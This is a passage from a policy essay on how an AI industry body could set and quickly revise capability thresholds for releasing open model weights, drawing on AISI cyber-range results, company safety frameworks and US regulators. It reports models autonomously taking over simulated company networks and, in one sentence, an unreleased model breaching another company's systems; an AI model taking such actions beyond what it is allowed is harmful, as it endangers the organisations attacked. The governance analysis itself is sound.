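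The trend is also a poor guide to when a model will reach a particular milestone. AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. That is 75 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or a little over six doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the trend predicts that a model would complete the attack about 29 months after Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, but Mythos Preview completed it after about seven months.

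This calculation goes wrong partly because it mixes test conditions. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest cyber model of its time. AISI also allowed up to 100 million tokens on the network instead of 2.5 million, and Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, far below 80 percent reliability. But an attacker can pay for more tokens and try again after a failure, so the looser conditions are more realistic for a rule on weights.

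In everyday work, however, models handle much shorter tasks than the trend suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. The formula depends only on growth, so a constant gap would not affect it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

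Doubling times may therefore differ between dangers. Attackers can check within minutes whether an exploit works, so cyberattacks are probably fairly similar to the benchmark tasks. Making a pathogen involves laboratory steps that can take weeks to confirm, which might give the drafters of a biological threshold more time. They would need separate measurements for biology before applying the cyber figures to it.

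### A standard begun in April 2026

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last one,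 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team and the head start weaken the result as evidence about real companies. But a decision about weights should rest on tests with the safeguards off, because anyone who downloads a model can remove them. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, which would not deter a criminal gang.

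In another set of tests, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, so those tests can still distinguish stronger models.

Suppose someone had asked an industry body in mid-April for a cyber threshold, citing the first result on The Last Ones. The table assumes that a grid-style procedure takes 24 months, which is shorter than two of the three NERC projects described earlier.

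| Date | Cyber results | 90-day procedure | 12-month procedure | Grid-style procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | First model finishes The Last Ones | Request | Request | Request |
| July 2026 | Two models have finished it; AISI publishes its estimate of the open-model lag | In force | First draft | Scoping |
| December 2026 | Two models beat Zero Energy in every completed run | In force for over four months | Revision after a first ballot | Still scoping, at NERC's 2019 average |
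| April 2027 | Not yet known | In force for nine months | In force | Drafting and balloting |
| April 2028 | Not yet known | In force for 21 months | In force for a year | In force |

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would triple between mid-April and December 1. In practice, the best result went from 3 successes in 10 attempts on a weakly defended network to 12 in 12 on a hardened one. A drafter who had allowed for a tripling in April would probably not have predicted that.

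The December result would not make an April threshold wrong, though. If it is dangerous to let anyone download a model that can take over a small company network, it is still dangerous after other models have taken over a larger one. Under the 90-day procedure, the rule would apply to more models. The drafters in the 12-month procedure might be tempted to replace The Last Ones with the newer test, because the best models now differ on that one. Doing so would raise the threshold and let members publish models that can take over the smaller network, and it might also require another round of comments.

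A slow procedure for weights is therefore harmful mainly because open models can reach the threshold before the rule exists. Whether they do depends on how far they trail closed models.

### The notice that closed models give

In every AISI test since 2023, the most capable cyber models have been closed. The lag of 4 to 7 months cited earlier comes from AISI's tests of two open models, published in July 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On The Last Ones, a whole-network test, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats whole-network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on, but these tests are closer to what an attacker needs to do.

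AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. An industry body could also use it to draft a standard, because a closed model that reaches a dangerous level shows roughly what an open model will be able to do some months later. If the body starts work when the first closed model reaches the threshold, it will finish before an open model reaches it, provided its procedure takes less time than the lag. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the 90-day procedure is the only one of the three that is short enough.

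In the April case, the 90-day rule would have taken effect in mid-July. At that point the best open model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. If the lag held, open models would reach Mythos Preview's April level between August and November 2026, while a body with a 12-month process was still working on its text. But they might take longer, because AISI warns that the lag can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

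Reporting delays can also shorten the notice. AISI published a different evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on September 28, about two months before its Zero Energy result. If the body learned of a new ability only when AISI reported it, the 4 to 7 months of notice would shrink to 2 to 5, and even a 90-day procedure could be too slow. Without that delay, a 12-month procedure would still have to start 5 to 8 months before any closed model reached the threshold. The body would have to rely on a forecast, and in November 2025 AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 8 months, well above the figure it adopted three months later.

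### When the lag shrinks or nobody can see it

The lag was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. If it fell by the same amount again, it would be 2 to 4 months, and a 90-day procedure would often finish too late even with no delay in reporting. The true lag may already be shorter than AISI's estimate, because AISI did not use special methods to improve the open models' results. Open models can be cheap to run. A full attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though repetition won't help much if the model lacks a necessary skill.

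The gap can also close without a new model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that the consulting firm tested the models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, then closed the gap. If harnesses do the same for open models, a threshold's safety margin has to allow for that too.

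An outside body gets no warning from a closed model that its developer keeps secret. OpenAI chose to announce before Astra's release that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber ability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. METR published that view on November 5, almost four months later, after an investigation with unusually good access. If an outside body had to wait as long for a cyber result, most or all of the lag would have passed.

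A new capability exists inside a company before outsiders can measure it, so the body could in principle start drafting months earlier if members had to report test results from unreleased models in confidence. Members would have some reason to resist, since the reports would reveal to competitors in the body how far ahead they were. The body could limit this problem by having independent staff receive the reports.

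The argument is weakest if the leading open developers never join. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, the open models AISI singled out for testing in July, all come from Chinese companies. If the best open model from a member trails them by another three months, the body would have 7 to 10 months to write a rule for its members, but anyone could already download a Chinese model with the same ability by the time a member's model reached the threshold. A faster ballot would not prevent that. The advance notice would be more useful to the companies and agencies that have to defend networks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

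## Ways to change a threshold within weeks or months

If open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, a full ballot will usually take too long. Regulators in other fields often have the same problem, and many keep the full procedure for the rule itself but use a shorter one for tests, lists and temporary measures.

### Moving the test into an annex

The body could put a threshold's tests, cut-offs and elicitation methods in a technical annex to the main rule. Members would vote once on the main rule, which would state the harm and what they must do about it. A smaller standing committee of testers would keep the annex current and could change it at two weeks' notice.

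Anti-doping rules in sport already keep the list that changes often separate from the main text. The World Anti-Doping Agency revises the World Anti-Doping Code about every six years, but it updates the list of banned substances at least once a year, on the advice of a standing expert group. Athletes can't argue before a tribunal that a substance shouldn't be on the list, so a dispute about one drug doesn't hold up enforcement.

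The same system shows how an annex can go wrong when it changes before anyone has worked out how to interpret the test. The agency banned the heart drug meldonium from January 1, 2016, and well over a hundred athletes tested positive within a few months. Some said they had stopped taking it before the ban. Scientists didn't know well enough how long traces stayed in the body, so the agency had to issue new guidance in April.

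A committee can also change policy through what looks like a technical correction. In the earlier cyberattack example, raising the cut-off from 45 to 60 percent would allow more risk, and switching to harder simulated networks would do the same less visibly. The body could guard against this by running the old and new tests on the same set of reference models. If any model failed the old test but passed the new one, the replacement would count as a loosening and need a ballot.

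Anthropic's experience supports keeping tests out of the main text. The first version of its policy specified evaluations in advance, but the company removed them in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic also dropped fixed elicitation rules, such as spending 1 percent of compute on elicitation, because new research could make them outdated.

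Anthropic required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than moving its tests into an annex. One company can work like that, but twelve competitors would each make the case differently, so an industry body would still need a common test.

OpenAI similarly keeps two separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties and depends on the compute thresholds in law, while the company continues to "use and evolve" its *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI can therefore revise the *Preparedness Framework* without changing the other document.

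### Review dates and expiry

A fixed review date requires the body to review a threshold even if nobody complains. It is the weakest of these methods because if the body misses the date, the old threshold stays in force. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality limits every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged for 30 years. In 2008, after a federal court ordered it to complete a review, it cut the limit by 90%.

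Companies can also change how often they run evaluations. Anthropic's original policy required them every three months. After one round ran late, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. But models now improve much faster than they did in 2024. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold in six months.

An expiry date has more force, because the rule ends unless the body acts. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration used an emergency power to put a whole class of fentanyl-related substances under its strictest controls. The law required only 30 days' notice, but the order would lapse after two years. Congress extended it several times and made the controls permanent in July 2025. Some scientists objected throughout that the controls made it hard to find out which of these substances were dangerous.

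A temporary restriction can last for years if renewing it is easier than examining it. An AI industry body could make renewal harder by requiring new test results each time. It would also have to decide which rule applies after a threshold expires. If the whole rule lapsed, members could publish the weights of any model, and a later vote could not undo the release. Letting only the latest change expire would be safer, because the previous threshold would return.

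### Interim standards

An interim standard puts a temporary text in force while drafters take the permanent one through the ordinary procedure. NERC's Sections 321 and 322 instead speed up permanent standards.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face a grave danger. The standard is binding as soon as OSHA publishes it and also serves as the draft of a permanent rule, which by law OSHA is supposed to issue within six months. In June 2021, OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect healthcare workers from COVID-19. In late December, while the Omicron wave was spreading through US hospitals, OSHA withdrew nearly all of the standard because it could not finish the permanent rule in time.

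OSHA's protection ended at its deadline, though no one had decided that the danger had passed. An AI body's six-month interim threshold could easily expire before a permanent one is ready, since NERC's scoping phase alone can take more than six months. The body would need either a faster ordinary procedure or the power to renew an interim threshold once, on new evidence.

### When the test is out of date

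The body can also decide in advance what members should do when it has no valid test. The cautious default is to withhold weights until a new test is ready.

US nuclear plants operate under a default of this kind. Their licences require regular tests of safety equipment, and if a plant misses one, it must generally treat the equipment as having failed, which can mean shutting down the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to allow a grace period of at most 24 hours. From 2001 it let plants delay a missed test for as long as the normal interval between tests, provided they assessed the risk. Equipment usually passes the late test, and an unnecessary shutdown also carries risks.

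The commission could relax its default because it knew from long experience how often the equipment passed. An AI body would have no such record for a new kind of model. Its problem also differs somewhat, because a developer may run a saturated test on time and still learn little from it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. On this basis, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, without having established that the model needed them. The rule did little harm to Anthropic's business because the company could still sell access to the model, whereas a developer of open weights would have to cancel the release.

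OpenAI's framework of April 2025 went further, requiring the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The first real case was Astra, in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, but continued some work on Astra.

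The default therefore slowed OpenAI without stopping it, and gave it a strong reason to write the missing requirements quickly. OpenAI defined stricter rules and began applying them within weeks. A default against publishing weights would instead put that pressure on the developer waiting to publish, while closed developers on the testing committee might be in no hurry to replace the test. The body could make all members compensate the waiting developer for each month of delay, which would give them a reason to keep the tests current.

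### How companies have revised their thresholds

Companies have shown that they can revise thresholds quickly. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. After the rewrite of February 2026, four more followed at intervals of 27 to 43 days. Anthropic clarified its ambiguous AI research threshold within 37 days of publishing it, about half the time that ANSI's fixed periods alone would take.

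Anthropic can change a threshold this fast because few people have to agree. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board approves it in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

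| Company and date | Change | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Ability to replicate and adapt autonomously now prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Looser | The level first chosen did not warrant those safeguards |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Tighter | Progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate risks |
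| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programs | Tighter | To clarify which abilities need more than existing safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion dropped; autonomous replication and nuclear risks moved to a research list | Looser | They did not meet the company's criteria for close tracking |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Self-improvement tracked separately from other kinds of autonomy | Mostly reorganized | A distinct risk that needs different tests |
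| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | New approach to models that might deceive their overseers | Tighter | To prepare for models that undermine human control |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter | Models might change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards needed at each threshold partly recast as recommendations for the industry | Looser | One company's restraint can't control the overall risk |
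| Anthropic, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | To match the threat of concern more closely |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI research threshold no longer met if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes | Looser | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |

Some of these changes are hard to classify. OpenAI's first framework (2023) had four risk levels and allowed release only if a model scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. The 2025 version has no such ceiling and allows release at the High level if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The two rules may lead to the same decision for a hosted model, but the older one was clearer for open weights. Few safeguards still work once weights are published, so a model rated High without safeguards would have kept that rating with them.

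Critics disagreed about whether the 2025 version was an improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible but the text a weak commitment, and had moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially for cyber. The review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* regretted the loss of the Low and Medium levels, which had helped readers judge how far a model was from danger. An industry body could keep a level like Medium as a warning to start work on the next test. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, pointed out that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI planned to handle those through its rules for users.

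Some changes have come at uncomfortable times. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its stronger security had to stop, eight days before it first applied that security to a released model. It revised the AI research threshold on July 8, 2026, a week before the date of the models that METR thinks may already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

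Companies may loosen a threshold when it starts to burden them, or they may discover that it is badly drawn only when a model gets close to it. Anthropic says its AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which fits the second explanation, and in November it announced that it had met the revised version anyway. OpenAI is also a counterexample to the first explanation, since it applied its Critical cyber threshold without changing it. It announced its doubts about Astra the day after reaching them, and *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, 25 days later.

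OpenAI is now revising the framework as well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite follows the Astra finding and an unreleased OpenAI model's breach of another company's systems. OpenAI has therefore tightened its practice before changing the text, much as a regulator does with an interim standard.

An industry body can't easily tell whether a proposed change to a threshold is an honest correction or merely convenient for a developer. But it can reduce the incentive to propose convenient changes, for example by ruling that a loosened threshold doesn't apply to models already submitted for testing.

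### Clauses about rivals

Several company frameworks allow weaker safeguards if a competitor acts irresponsibly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

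Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also made adopting its measures partly dependent on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

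The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy adds commitments that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures. These commitments replace part of a stricter one. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

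At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it.

An industry body would need to be stricter still, because an outside company could publish a dangerous model at any time, and a clause like OpenAI's would then let every member argue for an exception. If the body had such a clause at all, it should require a common team to fine-tune the outsider's model and run it through the body's own test. The exception should cover only models that score no higher than the outsider's. If the outsider's model had an upper bound of 48 percent, a member could ask to publish one at 47 but not one at 60. Even an exception this narrow would weaken the fixed ceiling meant to stop the public frontier from gradually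 rising, so it should go to a full ballot.

### Tightening faster than loosening

The main argument for making thresholds quick to tighten and slow to loosen is that a developer can release withheld weights later but can't take back published ones. Regulators already handle some types of change faster than others. US exchanges, for example, can put some rule changes into effect on the day they file them with the SEC.

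Suppose new evidence suggests a 20 percent chance that a model just below the cut-off is dangerous. Publishing a dangerous model costs 100 units of harm. Withholding a safe one costs 2 units a month in lost benefits, and withholding a dangerous one costs nothing. (These numbers are invented.) If *q* is the chance of danger and *T* the number of months before the body corrects a mistaken restriction, the expected costs are:

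- publish now: 100*q* = 20
- withhold: 2*T*(1 − *q*) = 1.6*T*

If the body can correct its mistake in six months, withholding causes a loss of 9.6 and is clearly better than releasing. If correction takes three years, withholding causes a loss of 57.6 and is much worse. The two options are equal at 12.5 months. The usual argument for caution therefore depends on the body being able to loosen a threshold quickly enough, which supporters of the argument may neglect. A restriction imposed quickly could do more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent if it might last indefinitely.

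The break-even point comes sooner if outsiders are about to publish a similar model. If withholding would prevent only half the harm, it is worth doing for just over six months.

The body can use the same method to decide how long to wait before loosening a threshold. Suppose it now puts the chance of danger at 10 percent, and a better test, ready in three months, would catch four out of five dangerous models. Loosening at once has an expected loss of 10. Waiting has an expected loss of 7.4, made up of 5.4 in lost benefits and 2 from dangerous models the test would miss. At a 5 percent chance of danger, the expected loss is 5 from loosening at once and 6.7 from waiting. Slow loosening is useful for gathering better evidence, but a delay is wasteful when the body is only working through its backlog.

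Open developers would object that unequal procedures lock in strict rules. Closed developers bear almost none of the 2 units a month lost to delay, so they could support every quick tightening and then oppose each loosening. They would also have reason to argue for a higher estimate of harm and a lower estimate of the loss from delay.

A natural safeguard is to have each quick tightening expire after a fixed time unless its supporters win a vote to keep it. The fentanyl controls suggest that expiry alone is not enough when renewal is routine, and OSHA's withdrawal shows that it can also end a measure too early. Expiry still seems worth having, provided that renewal requires new test results and that the old cut-off returns when a tightening lapses. But it can't protect open developers if their rivals control the renewal vote.

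### A two-level standard in outline

A standard for the cyberattack example might combine these devices. The full procedure is a 45-day comment period and a 10-day ballot, repeated if the ballot fails.

| Line | Specimen text | To tighten | To loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: harm | Published weights must not enable people without hacking skills to take over a moderately defended company network | Full procedure | Full procedure |
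| Rule 2: duty | Members withhold the weights of any model that reaches the cut-off in the annex | Full procedure | Full procedure |
| Rule 3: no valid test | Members withhold weights while the test is out of date; after 90 days an independent panel decides each case | Full procedure | Full procedure |
| Rule 4: changes | Who may change each line, and how | Full procedure | Full procedure |
| Annex 1: test | 200 simulated networks, current version | Committee, 14 days' notice | Full procedure |
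| Annex 2: cut-off | Upper bound of 45 percent after fine-tuning by a common team | Committee, 14 days' notice | Full procedure |
| Annex 3: elicitation | Minimum tools, attempts and computing budget | Committee, 14 days' notice | Full procedure |
| Annex 4: expiry of test | Six months after adoption | Committee, 14 days' notice | Full procedure |

The committee could make the annex stricter but never looser. It would have to take as much care with the elicitation line as with the cut-off, because both affect which models pass. Independent staff would use the reference models to decide whether a change made the annex stricter.

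Each of the committee's changes would lapse after six months unless a ballot confirmed it. Suppose that, in response to the first result on The Last Ones, the committee had announced on April 20, 2026 that the cut-off would fall from 45 to 35 percent. The change would have taken effect on May 4 and, unless confirmed, lapsed on November 4. That would have left time for three rounds of comment and balloting, with less than three weeks in total for redrafting between rounds.

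NERC's voters took far longer than six months to approve the physical security standard. A minority large enough to block a ballot might therefore defeat a tighter threshold by waiting for it to lapse. To prevent this, the committee could be allowed to renew a change once, for another six months, if new tests still supported it. The restriction would then last at most a year without the members' consent, slightly less than the 12.5 months after which it would stop being worthwhile in the example above.

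## What a regulator must approve, and how long approval takes

In a voluntary body, a committee could tighten a cut-off on 14 days' notice. If Congress made the body's rules binding, a government supervisor would normally have to approve each change before members had to follow it. Congress has set up different approval processes for electricity, securities and horseracing, and a cut-off could change much sooner under some of them than under others.

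### Three approval procedures

NERC files each grid standard with FERC under Section 215 of the Federal Power Act. FERC may approve a standard that is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC for more work. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, but it can't write one itself under Section 215.

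Section 215 sets no deadline for approval. FERC approved a new version of the physical security standard on September 10, 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report. That was twelve weeks after NERC's staff asked the board to adopt it. FERC took more than eight months to approve the standard that keeps solar plants running through disturbances, and a year to approve the first standard on monitoring inside control networks. In both of these slower cases, FERC first published its intended decision and took comments.

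Approval takes much longer if the regulator remands a standard, or sends it back. In April 2012 FERC remanded a planning standard because it found that one clause, on when companies could plan to cut off customers, was too vague. It did not approve a new version until October 2013.

FINRA files its rule changes with the SEC under Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC must approve a change that is consistent with the Act and the rules under it, and must disapprove any other. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets these limits, counted from the day the SEC publishes the proposal:

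- 30 days before the SEC can approve, unless it finds good cause to act sooner
- 45 days to approve, disapprove or open proceedings, or 90 with an extension
- 180 days to decide after opening proceedings, or 240 with an extension

If the SEC misses a deadline, the change counts as approved. Before any of these periods begin, the SEC can also return a filing that doesn't meet its formal requirements. It normally has seven business days to return a filing, but it has 21 days if the filing is very long and is either complex or raises new issues, as a capability threshold might.

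The SEC used nearly all of its allotted time to review a Nasdaq rule on the diversity of company boards, publishing the proposal on December 11, 2020 and approving it 238 days later. In December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the rule down because it did not serve the purposes of the Act. A court could likewise strike down a capability threshold years after the agency approved it.

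The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit, writes national rules on doping and racetrack safety under a 2020 law. The Federal Trade Commission has 60 days from publication to approve or disapprove each rule. It must approve a rule that is consistent with the law and with rules it has already approved. If it disapproves, it has 30 days to recommend changes, and the Authority can then resubmit.

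The FTC approved the racetrack safety rule in March 2022, about two months after publishing it. It rejected the Authority's first anti-doping submission because a court had just ruled against the Authority's powers, not because of the rule's content. The FTC took the full 60 days to approve the second submission in early 2023, and the anti-doping program started in May 2023 instead of January.

| | FERC and NERC | SEC and FINRA | FTC and the horseracing Authority |
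|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory, in the public interest | Consistent with the Act and the rules under it | Consistent with the law and approved rules |
| Deadline after publication | None | 45 to 240 days | 60 days |
| If the agency does nothing | The standard never takes effect | The change counts as approved | The rule doesn't take effect |
| Can the agency change the text? | No, but it can order a standard on a topic | Yes | Yes, since December 2022 |
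| What takes effect before approval | Nothing | Interpretations, fees and some minor changes | Guidance |
| Time taken in the cases above | About 3 to 12 months | 238 days | About 60 days |

### The limit on private lawmaking

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can let private bodies make binding law. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a new version in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. An AI body that let closed developers impose a cut-off on open ones, without agency oversight, would look uncomfortably like the 1936 law.

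*National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) states the modern test for the Fifth Circuit. A private body can exercise the government's powers only if it is subordinate to a public agency that oversees its work and can overrule it.

The horseracing law originally failed this test. The FTC could check whether a rule was consistent with the law but could not question the policy behind it. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to second-guess the Authority. The Fifth Circuit held the arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022. The next month, Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA.

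The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have all since accepted the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's rulemaking, as FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports. The judges asked what the FTC had the power to do, not whether its staff understood horse racing. An agency with little AI expertise could therefore formally satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine while approving whatever the industry body sent it.

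FERC can't edit NERC's standards, but it can reject one because it disagrees with the policy, which the FTC originally could not do with the horseracing authority's rules. That power probably makes FERC a strong enough supervisor under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that some courts have indicated that a supervisor must also be able to edit rules. An AI law could avoid the question by giving the supervisor the power to edit the industry body's rules, as the SEC can edit FINRA's.

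Courts disagree about enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority could not constitutionally investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's permission, because the FTC could review a penalty only after the Authority had enforced the law. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025 because the FTC had the final say over both the rules and their enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, and the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court to hear their case (*Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026). Until the Supreme Court settles this, an AI body would be safer leaving searches, fines and injunctions to its supervisor.

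The main FINRA case also concerned enforcement. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA found a brokerage, Alpine Securities, had violated an order more than 35,000 times, and tried to expel it through an expedited process. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The legal blog Notice & Comment explains that expulsion would have forced Alpine to close its securities business, and a later SEC decision could not have undone that. The court's order did not cover FINRA's other sanctions.

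FINRA then changed its rules to require SEC review before an expedited expulsion. In April 2026 a district judge dismissed most of Alpine's remaining claims and ruled that its claim about the right to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

The reasoning in Alpine partly supports tightening thresholds quickly. A developer that needlessly withholds its weights for two months loses users and revenue, but it can still publish them afterward. A startup that depends on a single open release might reasonably object that a two-month delay would put it out of business, as expulsion would have done to Alpine.

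Another objection, based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, would affect the whole body. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's officials exercise executive power without the appointment the clause requires, so a FINRA for AI would be unlawful too. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the horseracing Authority, holding that the Authority isn't a government entity. Gulf Coast Racing, one of the plaintiffs, asked the Supreme Court to review the question. Supreme Court Report, a site that tracks the Court's docket, put the chance of review at 28 percent, against a base rate of about 4 percent.

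The question was still unsettled on December 3, when Berry (2026) argued in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the directors of such entities should be appointed as federal officers. If the Court agreed, AI developers could not elect the directors of a body with binding powers on their own.

### Can a new cut-off bind members before approval?

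Under the electricity and horseracing laws, an industry body can't avoid the need for approval by putting a binding number in a technical annex. Section 215 of the electricity law defines a reliability standard as a requirement that FERC has approved, so such a number would have no force until FERC approved it. The horseracing law is an even closer parallel to a cut-off score, because it requires the Authority to submit the "allowable limits" of permitted medications for approval. The securities law also usually requires approval, with some exceptions.

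In the earlier example, the committee announced on April 20, 2026 that the cut-off would fall from 45 to 35 percent on May 4. If the supervisor had published the change for comment that day, it would have had to decide by June 19 under the FTC's deadline. It could have approved the change from May 20 under the SEC's timetable, or sooner with good cause, but could also have taken until December 16. Open models would probably have reached the level of ability that prompted the change by that December date, since they were expected to reach it between August and November based on the estimated lag.

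Approval time adds to the time the body's own procedure takes. A 90-day procedure followed by 60 days of review takes about five months, and with 240 days of review the total is about eleven months. Open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months. The supervisor could save some time by reviewing the draft while members vote on it, but it might have to start again if the vote changed the text.

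The nondelegation doctrine protects people from private coercion, so a developer could use it to challenge a tighter threshold, which is the kind of change where speed matters most. A looser threshold coerces nobody, and a member that wanted to publish its weights would have no reason to sue. But loosening a threshold could lead to the release of weights that should have been withheld, and a release can't be undone. A law for an AI body should probably require a regulator's approval before any loosening, even if the courts would not require it.

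### Routes that might save time

The supervisor could approve a method instead of a number. NERC's cold-weather standard gives a formula for the temperature each power plant has to prepare for, based on hourly local records since 2000. The plant's owner recalculates the temperature periodically, and FERC doesn't have to approve each result because it approved the formula.

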